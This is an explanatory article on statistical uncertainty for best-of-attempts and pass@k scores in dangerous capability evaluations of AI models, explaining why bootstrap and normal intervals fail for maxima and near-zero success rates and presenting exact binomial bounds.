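# Uncertainty estimates for best-of-attempts results in dangerous capability evaluations

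## What best-of-attempts results measure and what an interval should cover

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes comparing a system's performance on these tasks with a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make the harm possible. For example, instead of having an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, a tester can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. AI companies cite such results when they explain how risky a new model is, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute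 (AISI) run their own evaluations.

Testers often give the model several tries at each task and keep the best outcome, mainly because an attacker needs only one success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, allows maximum scores extra weight because a single dangerous output could have serious consequences. Testers also want to know what the model can do at its best, and one unlucky try may hide that. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks, since real users often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. That argument is strongest where success is obvious, as when a stolen password opens an account, and weaker where the user cannot tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed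 one or where each failed try might alert a defender.

Keeping only the best outcome discards how often the model succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. With safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The best-of-attempts result would be "solved" for that record, but also for 1 success in 12 runs.

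### Attempts, success probability and pass@k

An attempt is one complete try by the model, or by an attacker against it, at one task, which the evaluator grades as success or failure or gives a score. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. It is defined for a model under a fixed elicitation setup, which consists of the prompt, the tools, the scaffold (the software that lets a model act in many steps), any fine-tuning, and the compute budget. Changing the setup can change p a lot. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Anthropic's model in April 2026 with up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt, performance was still rising at that limit.

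Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, pass@k is 0.83 for five attempts and 0.97 for ten. With p = 0.6, it is already 0.99 for five, so a model that is twice as reliable can look only slightly better once k is large. When the attempts are attacks on a model's safeguards, the same quantity is called attack success rate at k (ASR@k). *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for both solved mathematics problems and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

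They define pass@k for a whole set of tasks by applying the formula to each task separately and then averaging the results. An easy mistake is to average the success probabilities first and apply the formula once, which overstates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because extra attempts add little on a task that the model already solves most of the time.

The formula also requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, describes a misuse in which analysts count each test case run on a single submission as a separate attempt, so one program run on twenty test cases is counted as twenty attempts instead of one.

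### Confidence intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

A confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the data by a fixed procedure. If the analyst reran the evaluation many times and computed a new interval each time, a stated share of those intervals, usually 95%, should contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. A procedure labeled 95% can have much lower coverage, and an analyst cannot detect the shortfall from a single interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares interval methods for small AI evaluations on coverage, width, and worst coverage in any one scenario. Worst coverage matters here because a method can do well on average and still do badly when successes are rare.

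A one-sided bound puts all the permitted error on one side. The true value should lie above a 95% upper bound in at most 5% of repetitions, and below a 95% lower bound in at most 5%. A two-sided 95% interval with equal tails allows 2.5% error on each side, so its upper end is a 97.5% upper bound, which is slightly more cautious than a 95% upper bound.

For an average over many tasks, the usual interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the average would typically vary between repeated evaluations. Miller (2024) recommends this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the statistic or the sampling scheme is complicated. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the n observed, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread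 of the recomputed results estimates how much the result would vary if the evaluation were actually repeated. This method works well for averages but can fail badly for maxima.

All of these tools presuppose a "true value" and an idea of what a repetition would be. In best-of-attempts work neither is obvious.

### Six quantities in one small log

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, all under the same setup. Each task is a 20-step intrusion, and an attempt succeeds if the model completes all 20 steps.

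| Task | Successes | Observed success rate | Chance of a success in 5 attempts, from that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

On task C, the ten attempts reached 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 14 steps. With k = 5, an evaluator could report at least six things from this log.

| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed best | Tasks solved at least once in this run | 2 of 3 |
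| Fixed-task pass@k | Chance of a success in k fresh attempts, averaged over these tasks | 0.47 |
| New-task pass@k | The same chance, averaged over all tasks of this kind | 0.47 |
| Expected best score | Average top score among k attempts | 11.2 steps (task C) |
| Ceiling | Highest score the model could reach at all | At least 14 steps (task C) |
| Best-setup result | Any of these under the best elicitation setup | Unknown: one setup tried |

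The observed best records what happened in the logged attempts, so it has no error apart from grading mistakes. But it depends on the number of attempts. If p on task B is 0.1, the model would fail all ten attempts in 35% of reruns, and the headline result would drop to one task out of three. With fifty attempts, this would almost never happen. Two models can therefore be compared on their observed best only if both had the same number of attempts. AISI's chart of progress on a range called The Last Ones shades the area between each model's lowest and highest runs, and the models had between 5 and 15 runs depending on the token budget. This shaded band tends to widen as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

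Fixed-task pass@k concerns the next five attempts at each of tasks A, B and C. Its standard error is about 0.10, nearly all of it from task B, where there was one success but there could easily have been none or two. The estimate would have been 0.33 with no successes on B and 0.55 with two. (The 0.47 comes from putting observed rates into the formula; the standard unbiased estimator gives 0.50.) Task C adds nothing to the standard error because its ten attempts all failed and so show no spread. This is a fault in the calculation, since p on task C need not be zero. Pooling the tasks would be worse still, because seven successes in thirty attempts is a rate of 0.23, which the formula turns into 0.74 instead of 0.47.

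New-task pass@k has the same estimate but a much larger standard error. The three tasks gave 0.99, 0.41 and 0, a spread that produces a standard error of about 0.29. The 1.96 rule then gives an interval from −0.10 to 1.03, which includes every possible value, so the three results provide almost no information about a fourth task.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same distinction for ordinary accuracy scores. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the two measures had similar point estimates but different intervals, and some pairs of models differed significantly on benchmark accuracy but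 not on generalized accuracy.

Estimating the expected best score requires graded results rather than pass or fail. For task C, the average top score across all 252 possible groups of five from the ten attempts is 11.2 steps, compared with a plain mean of 7.1. Half of those groups include the attempt that reached step 14. If that attempt had stopped at step 10, the estimate would have been two steps lower, so even with ten attempts, the estimate depends heavily on a single one.

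The log gives only a lower bound on the model's capability ceiling. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an evaluation's result as the highest level of danger that any test detects. It assumes that tests for dangers beyond the model's real level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The size of this downward bias depends on how sensitive the tests are near the model's true level, which must be estimated from evidence outside the log.

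Reporting the best setup's result introduces a different kind of error. Suppose the evaluator tries three prompts on task B, with ten attempts each, and p is 0.1 under every prompt. The best of the three will show 1.8 successes on average, compared with 1 for a single prompt, so reporting the best score nearly doubles the measured success rate on average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, tells evaluators to tune prompts and settings on separate data from that used for the final result. It ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

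The same guide notes that choosing between pass@k, a majority vote and a mean changes what an evaluation measures, and it suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. For most misuse questions, fixed-task or new-task pass@k is a better target than the observed best, because k can be set to the number of tries an attacker would plausibly get rather than the number the testing budget allowed.

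### Variation between attempts and variation between tasks

The gap between 0.10 and 0.29 in the example comes from two sources of chance. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder.

Miller treats the tasks as random draws from a large unseen population and splits the variance of an average score accordingly. With T tasks and n attempts at each,

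variance of the average = (variance of p across tasks + average attempt variance / n) / T.

Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. In Miller's worked case, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the task variance 1/12 and the attempt variance of a single try 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who has already run ten attempts per task and wants a more precise estimate for tasks of this kind should generally write more tasks.

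The balance between the two sources of variation differs from test to test, even at equal scores. NIST compared two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and their accuracy varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their repeated answers to the same question were less consistent, and their accuracy varied less between questions. Best-of-attempts scores on the two parts would be very different, because repeated attempts help when a model's answers to a question vary but do little when it nearly always gets the question wrong.

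*EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on epigenomics data, gives each agent three attempts per problem and computes intervals over problems, because repeated attempts at one problem are not independent samples of the benchmark. Miller objects to pooling all attempts into one standard error for the same reason. Ten tries at each of three tasks are not thirty independent observations about tasks in general. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also computes the error bars on its pass@k curves from the spread between tasks.

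*ICAT* (2026), which tests how well video-generating models predict physical accidents, resamples test cases to put intervals around best-of-8 scores. The best model scores 0.50, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.53. *ICAT* warns that these intervals leave out the uncertainty from new model draws. For a claim about new cases, the intervals already include that uncertainty, provided the draws for different cases were independent, because random variation in each case's eight draws contributes to the spread between cases. For a claim about only the cases tested, the interval should cover just the variation from new draws, and resampling cases usually makes it too wide. NIST found that pattern for benchmark accuracy, where intervals from the simple spread between questions were much wider than necessary.

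Other evaluators resample both tasks and attempts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this for its chemical and biological tests, so that its intervals reflect both the limited number of questions and the variation in the model's answers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) resamples tasks and runs together 1,000 times to estimate how long a cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For a claim about new tasks, this method tends to make the interval too wide, because the differences between task results already include some attempt noise and resampling the attempts adds it again. A bigger limitation for AISI is that only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models depend on very few tasks, however many times each one is run.

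### Lower bounds for presence, upper bounds for absence

An evaluator who says that a capability is present risks overstating it, and so needs a lower bound. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task under the test conditions. Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states more generally that a success sets a lower bound on capability but does not show how far above it the true level lies.

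A claim about how often the model succeeds needs more evidence. For example, 3 successes in 10 attempts narrowly fail to show, at the 95% level, that Mythos Preview solves that range in more than a tenth of attempts. A model with p = 0.1 would still succeed three or more times in ten attempts about 7% of the time.

An evaluator who says that a capability is absent risks understating it, and so needs an upper bound below the level of concern. A model with p = 0.2 fails ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, yet it has a 67% chance of at least one success in the next five. A point estimate of zero after ten failures therefore does not justify a claim of absence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, state the requirement as a one-sided test. The evaluator sets a safety threshold for the success probability in advance, and concludes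 that the capability is absent only if the data show that the true rate is below it. The paper applies the test to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative findings had too little data for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

The threshold has to refer to the same quantity as the bound. If an evaluator shows that p is below 0.01, an attacker with 100 independent attempts could still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. STREAM recommends that developers state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and in one of its invented examples a score under 60% counts as strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. In another, a fictional model has a mean of 47.3% (interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and a best run of 68.8%. Under a 60% threshold, the mean would rule out the capability, but the best run would not. The example gives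 an interval for the mean but none for the maximum, although according to STREAM the maximum should reveal the most concerning output.

Even a correct upper bound applies only to the setup and tasks used to compute it. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI declined to infer that the model was weak at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. A newer checkpoint of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts the following month. Better elicitation can change results even more. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cyber tests on which Meta reported weak performance, which it took to rule out dangerous capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose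 from 5% to 100%.

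## Why the usual intervals fail for a maximum

A claim that a capability is absent requires an upper bound, and for best-of-attempts results the two most common interval methods, the bootstrap and the 1.96 rule, often give one that is far too low. Both estimate uncertainty from the spread of the observed results. But how high a maximum could go depends on results that nobody has observed yet, and when every attempt ends the same way, the observed spread is zero.

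### Resampling never goes above the best score

Bickel and Freedman published the standard demonstration in 1981, and Horowitz (2018) repeats it in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*. In it, scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown ceiling θ. The analyst estimates θ with the highest of n scores and wants to know how far below θ that estimate is likely to be.

The true distribution of the gap between θ and the maximum can be derived directly. One score falls below θ − z/n with probability 1 − z/(nθ). All n scores fall below it with probability (1 − z/(nθ))^n, which approaches e^(−z/θ) as n grows. The scaled gap n(θ − maximum) therefore tends to an exponential distribution. Smaller gaps are more likely than larger ones, but a gap of exactly zero has probability zero.

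In the bootstrap, the n observed scores stand in for the unknown distribution, so the sample maximum stands in for θ. The analyst draws n scores with replacement and checks how far the resampled maximum falls below the sample maximum. A single draw misses the top score with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The resampled maximum therefore equals the sample maximum with probability

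1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

which is 65% for ten scores, 64% for fifty, and about 63% in the limit. Nearly two thirds of the bootstrap distribution sits in a spike at a gap of zero, where the true distribution has nothing. Collecting more scores does not remove the spike.

The most common bootstrap interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled maxima. No resampled maximum can exceed the sample maximum, which always lies below θ, so the interval never contains θ, however many scores there are. Some software instead reflects the interval about the sample maximum, so that it extends as far above the maximum as the percentile interval extends below it. For uniform scores, the reflected interval contains θ only 87.5% of the time, whether there are ten scores or a thousand. With ten uniform scores, a valid 95% upper bound has to be 35% above the highest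 score.

For example, the best attempt at Task C in the hypothetical log reached step 14 of 20, and the next three reached steps 9, 8 and 7. The resampled maximum is 14 in 65% of resamples, 9 in 24%, 8 in 8% and 7 in 3%, so the percentile interval runs from 7 to 14. This interval makes no sense for the model's ceiling. The model has already reached step 14, so its ceiling can't be any of the lower values in the interval, and the interval excludes 15 to 20, where the ceiling could still be.

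Horowitz lists the maximum among several statistics for which the ordinary bootstrap fails no matter how much data there is. The bootstrap works for averages, and for statistics that behave like averages in large samples, because their errors approach a normal distribution, while the error of a maximum does not. Drawing resamples smaller than the original sample can make the bootstrap work for some of the statistics Horowitz lists.

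### Records in which every attempt agrees

Pass-or-fail results have a simpler version of the same problem. If all ten attempts fail, every resample also consists of ten failures, so the bootstrap interval for p is [0, 0], and so is the interval for pass@k at any k. Yet when p = 0.05, all ten attempts fail 60% of the time, so the 95% percentile interval contains the true p only 40% of the time.

The normal approximation has the same defect. Its standard error for a success rate is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate over n attempts, which is zero when r is 0 or 1. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for agents that operate mobile apps, where evaluators may make only a few attempts per task. It reports that with three attempts, the normal interval could cover the true rate as little as 25%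 of the time. When the true rate p is 0.1, for example, all three attempts fail in 73% of evaluations, and the interval then shrinks to a point at zero.

The 1.96 rule also fails with one success. On task B, with 1 success in 10, it gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.29. Anyone can cut the negative lower end off at zero, but it is a sign that the normal curve fits badly and that the upper end is unreliable too.

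In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to estimate how much this matters on average. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew a model's true accuracy uniformly at random between 0 and 1, generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely on small tests, even with 10,000 resamples each. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some models' normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 100%, and others had zero width.

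The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over every accuracy from 0 to 1, and most of those lie far from the extremes, whereas dangerous capability evaluations often deal with success rates near zero. If p is 0.01, all of a hundred attempts fail in 37% of evaluations, and the normal interval contains p in only 63% of them.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a similar result for text classifiers. Across samples of 10 to 250 texts and true rates from 0.5 to 0.95, the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods tested. Anglin proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For ten failures, this changes the bootstrap interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.25]. This is much better, but the upper end comes entirely from the invented success,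 and exact binomial bounds need no such addition.

### OpenAI's note on its own intervals

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. For the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI computed intervals with a bootstrap that resamples the model's attempts at each problem. It warns there that this method "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets" and can make intervals too tight, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. OpenAI repeated the note almost word for word in its system card for GPT-5, but the note no longer appears in the corresponding passage of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

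OpenAI attributes the underestimate to variation in difficulty between problems, which resampling attempts leaves out. This is correct for claims about new tasks, where the omission can matter a lot. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, intervals that resampled only the attempts covered the true score of a whole test suite 17% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that also resampled the task scenarios and their configurations. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't apply to claims about only the tested problems, because differences in difficulty are not an error there. The intervals are still too narrow near 0%, because resampling ten failures cannot show how much the model's results vary from one attempt to the next.

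The note also covers only pass@1, the success rate of single attempts. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI reported pass@12 from 16 attempts at each challenge. The standard estimate of pass@12 is the share of all possible groups of 12 attempts that contain at least one success. With 16 attempts, this is 0 if none succeeded, 0.75 if one did, and 0.95 if two did. Because no value between 0 and 0.75 is possible, one lucky attempt can change the estimate from no chance of solving a challenge within 12 attempts to a 75% chance.

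OpenAI's results include such a case. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, failed all 16 attempts at a simulated intrusion called Simple Privilege Escalation. When OpenAI later ran 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card, the agent succeeded once, which OpenAI attributed to the larger number of trials. This is plausible, because a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average will fail 16 in a row 58% of the time. By the standard formula, the estimate of pass@12 rises from 0 to 0.40, although resampling the first 16 attempts would have given an interval of [0, 0]. A smaller GPT-5 model solved the same scenario twice in 30 attempts, just one more success than the agent, which gives an estimate of 0.65.

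### Coverage of best-of-k curves

An evaluator who does not want to choose one value of k can plot the expected best score against k. Machine-learning researchers have used such curves since 2019 to report hyperparameter searches, in which they train a model many times with randomly chosen settings and keep the best version. The same statistics apply to repeated attempts by one model if the attempts are independent draws from one distribution.

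Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found two faults in how researchers estimated these curves. The first is bias. The original estimator averages the top score over groups of k runs drawn with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once in a group. This makes the estimate too low on average whenever k is above 1 and the scores vary. For the best of five attempts on task C, the original estimator gives 10.5 steps, while the unbiased version, which uses each attempt at most once per group, gives 11.2. In one of their examples, with 25 runs, the bias reversed the ranking of two text classifiers.

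The second fault is in the confidence intervals. Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to real results from four text classifiers, so they knew the true curve. They then drew samples of 50 runs, computed 95% percentile intervals from 5,000 resamples, and counted how often the intervals contained the true expected best of k. They did this 1,000 times for every k from 1 to 50. Coverage started near 95% but fell to about 70% by k = 20.

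Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, repeated the test with the unbiased estimator included and a smoothing method that stays within the limits of the score. Coverage again started close to 95% for small k and then collapsed, so removing the bias does not fix the bootstrap's coverage. Their test reused data from Tang and colleagues, so it checks the method more than it adds new evidence. They also show that a curve without an interval gives little indication of how much it depends on the sample. In one sample of 25 runs, the more complex of two classifiers eventually won, but in another sample of 25 it never did. They also construct bands that do keep their stated coverage.

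Tang and colleagues explain the collapse by proving that, unless the sample contains the highest possible score, the error in the estimated distribution of the best of k approaches its maximum exponentially fast as k grows. A simpler calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose an evaluator runs n attempts and then k more under the same setup, with scores fine-grained enough that ties are rare. The best of all n + k attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that a new attempt beats the old record is k/(n + k), whereas in the bootstrap it is zero.

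| Attempts already run (n) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 9% |

With 50 attempts, a bootstrap interval for the best of five leaves out the 9% chance that five new attempts would include a score higher than any of the 50. This may be tolerable if new records are usually only slightly higher than old ones. For the best of 50, the chance left out is 50%. The intervals therefore tend to be too low, which in a dangerous capability evaluation makes the model look safer than it is.

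### When resampling is acceptable

Despite these failures, the bootstrap is reasonable for best-of-attempts results when n is much larger than k. As n grows with k fixed, the chance of a new record among the next k attempts shrinks toward zero, and the average over groups of k attempts starts to behave like an ordinary average. The table suggests that n should be at least ten times k for graded scores, and more if a few attempts score far above the rest.

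For pass-or-fail results, the attempts at a task should include several successes and several failures. There is no exact threshold, but with only one or two of either, a rerun could easily produce none, which would shrink the interval to a point. The interval is much more reliable for task A, with six successes and four failures, than for task B, with one success, even though both had ten attempts.

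Having many tasks also helps, because the result is an average over tasks and no single task matters much. For a claim about new tasks, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts as they are. This works only if the estimate for each task is unbiased, since averaging over more tasks reduces random error but not bias. Suppose p is 0.1 on every task and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each. True pass@5 is 0.41, but putting the observed rates into the formula gives 0.35 on average. With 400 tasks, the 95% interval would be about 0.06 wide and would almost never include 0.41. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval and make its coverage worse.

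In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) tested the bootstrap based on observed rates in a large simulation and found too little coverage in 41 of 135 combinations of conditions. Most of the failures occurred with only 32 attempts per problem or when the target was pass@1024. Coverage was adequate in the other 94, so the bootstrap can work under favorable conditions. But 32 attempts provide little information about the outcome of 1,024. A problem with p = 0.001 will almost certainly show no success in 32 attempts, yet the chance of at least one success in 1,024 is 64%. Ye concludes that when k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k.

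The same conditions apply to attacks on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working. The benchmark contained 1,810 attacks, but the 8.5% is an average across the harmful behaviors they aimed to produce. A bootstrap interval for that average would be sound if there were many such behaviors, each with far more than 15 attempts, but much less reliable if the 8.5% came mainly from a few behaviors that attackers could trigger nearly every time.

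### Warning signs

The clearest sign of trouble is an interval of zero width, which means that all the attempts had the same result. A reader should treat such an interval as missing. The problem is harder to spot when the evaluator reports only an average over tasks, as with task C in the hypothetical log, so it helps to know how many tasks had no successes. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra card that a zero observed rate of attacks on planted targets does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test covered only two kinds of target. A reader would also need to know how many runs produced the zero.

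Another bad sign is an upper endpoint that equals the best observation. If an evaluator reports a top score of 14 steps with an interval from 7 to 14, the upper end provides no information about what the next attempts might achieve. Listing the resampled results makes the fault obvious. On task C, one value accounts for 65% of them, and four values, including that one, account for nearly all of them. A trustworthy bootstrap distribution spreads over many values.

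The last check is to delete the most successful attempt and recompute. Without the attempt that reached step 14, the expected best of five on task C falls from 11.2 steps to 8.4. Without its only success, task B's estimated pass@5 drops from 0.50 to 0. When one attempt changes the result this much, the evaluator needs more attempts or a method that allows for unseen outcomes. Taking 100,000 resamples instead of 1,000 will not help, because they all come from the same n attempts.

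## Intervals for pass@k when more than k attempts were run

An evaluator who has run more than k attempts at a task does not need the bootstrap for pass-or-fail results. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes, c, in n attempts follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The evaluator can therefore calculate the error of an estimate directly and, for a single task, build an interval with at least 95% coverage. With many tasks, choosing an interval is harder because it also depends on what the evaluator assumes about how p varies between tasks.

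### Averaging over every group of k attempts

The standard estimator uses every group of k attempts that the log contains. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised this formula in 2021 when they evaluated code-writing models. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that it is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated evaluations. Because the attempts are independent, any group of k of the n attempts chosen before looking at the results contains a success with probability exactly pass@k. This holds for every group, so the average over all groups has expected value pass@k. The groups overlap heavily, which affects how much the average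 varies but not its expected value. With fewer than k attempts there are no groups to average, and Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimator exists.

Suppose a model succeeds in one of 20 attempts and we want to estimate pass@10. Half of the 184,756 possible groups of ten attempts include the successful one, so the estimate is 50%. With one success in n attempts, the estimate is always k/n. With two successes in 20 attempts, the pass@10 estimate is 1 − (10/20) × (9/19), or 76%. Multiplying fractions this way avoids computing large binomial coefficients.

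The plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, substitutes the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula for pass@k. For one success in 20 attempts, it estimates pass@10 at 40%. The estimator is too low on average because, like the original estimator of best-of-k curves, it in effect draws its groups with replacement. Algebraically, the bias arises because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. When the observed rate is too low, the estimated chance that all k attempts fail rises by more than it falls when the observed rate is too high by the same amount. If p is 0.05, true pass@10 is 40%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts averages 34%.

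*QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, rejects the plug-in formula for its "excessive variance". In this example, the plug-in estimate varies less than the unbiased one, with a standard error of 0.28 against 0.32, and its typical error is slightly smaller even when bias is included. The reason to prefer the unbiased estimator is that averaging over many tasks largely cancels random errors but does not remove bias.

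The same idea works for graded scores. Walder and Karkhanis sort the n scores from lowest to highest and give the score in position i the weight C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), which is the share of groups of k in which it is the best. The top score gets weight k/n, so the single attempt that reached step 14 on task C in the hypothetical log had half the weight in the expected best of five.

### How much the estimate varies

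An average of a function over all subsets of a fixed size is known as a U-statistic, and Hoeffding worked out its large-sample variance in 1948. The calculation for pass@k, which Walder and Karkhanis set out, asks how much one attempt matters to its group. If the attempt succeeds, the group certainly contains a success. If it fails, the group contains one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1). The difference is (1 − p)^(k−1), and since a single attempt has variance p(1 − p), its contribution has variance p(1 − p)^(2k−1). Hoeffding's theorem multiplies this by k²/n:

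variance ≈ k² p(1 − p)^(2k−1) / n.

*MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during training, approximates the variance by the delta method, which gives the same expression by multiplying the variance of the observed success rate by the squared slope of the pass@k curve.

The approximation requires n to be much larger than k. As k approaches n, the groups become nearly identical, and averaging over them removes little noise. At k = n there is only one group, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. With n = k = 20 and p = 0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.026, but the true value is 0.107. A normal curve also fits badly because only a few widely spaced estimates are possible, as with OpenAI's pass@12 results.

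An exact variance is available for any n and k. If h(c) is the estimate after c successes, then

variance = Σ h(c)² × (chance of c successes) − (pass@k)²,

where the sum runs from c = 0 to n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business workflows, gives this formula, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives an exact variance by counting how far the groups overlap. So Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, are mistaken when they say that pass@k has no closed-form variance and leaves analysts dependent on approximations such as the bootstrap.

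The normal interval is unreliable even with an exact variance formula, because the evaluator still has to substitute c/n for the unknown p and assume a normal distribution. For one success in 20 attempts, the estimated standard error of pass@10 is 0.32, and the 95% interval runs from −14% to 114%. If the true p is 0.05, intervals built this way contain the true pass@10 in only 57% of evaluations. In another 36%, the model never succeeds and the interval contains only zero. In the remaining 8% or so, the model succeeds three or more times and the whole interval lies above the true value.

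### An exact interval for one task

A better method is to build an interval for p and convert its limits to pass@k. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) takes its limits directly from the binomial distribution. The upper limit is the value of p at which c or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the value at which c or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Standard statistical software includes this interval, usually called "exact".

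Because pass@k always rises with p, the converted interval contains the true pass@k exactly when the original interval contains the true p, so it is also guaranteed at least 95% coverage. The method doesn't use a normal approximation, and it works however close k is to n.

For one success in 20 attempts, the lower limit solves 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.0013. The upper limit solves (1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.249. Substituting both limits into 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives an interval for pass@10 of 1% to 94%.

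| Successes in 20 attempts | Unbiased pass@10 | Plug-in pass@10 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 1% to 94% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 12% to 98% |
| 3 | 89% | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 60% to 99.9% |

The interval in the first row is hardly more informative than no interval, but it accurately reflects what one success in 20 attempts can support. A reader who saw only "pass@10 = 50%" would not know how uncertain that estimate is. For a claim that needs only one bound, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 91% and the lower bound is 2.5%.

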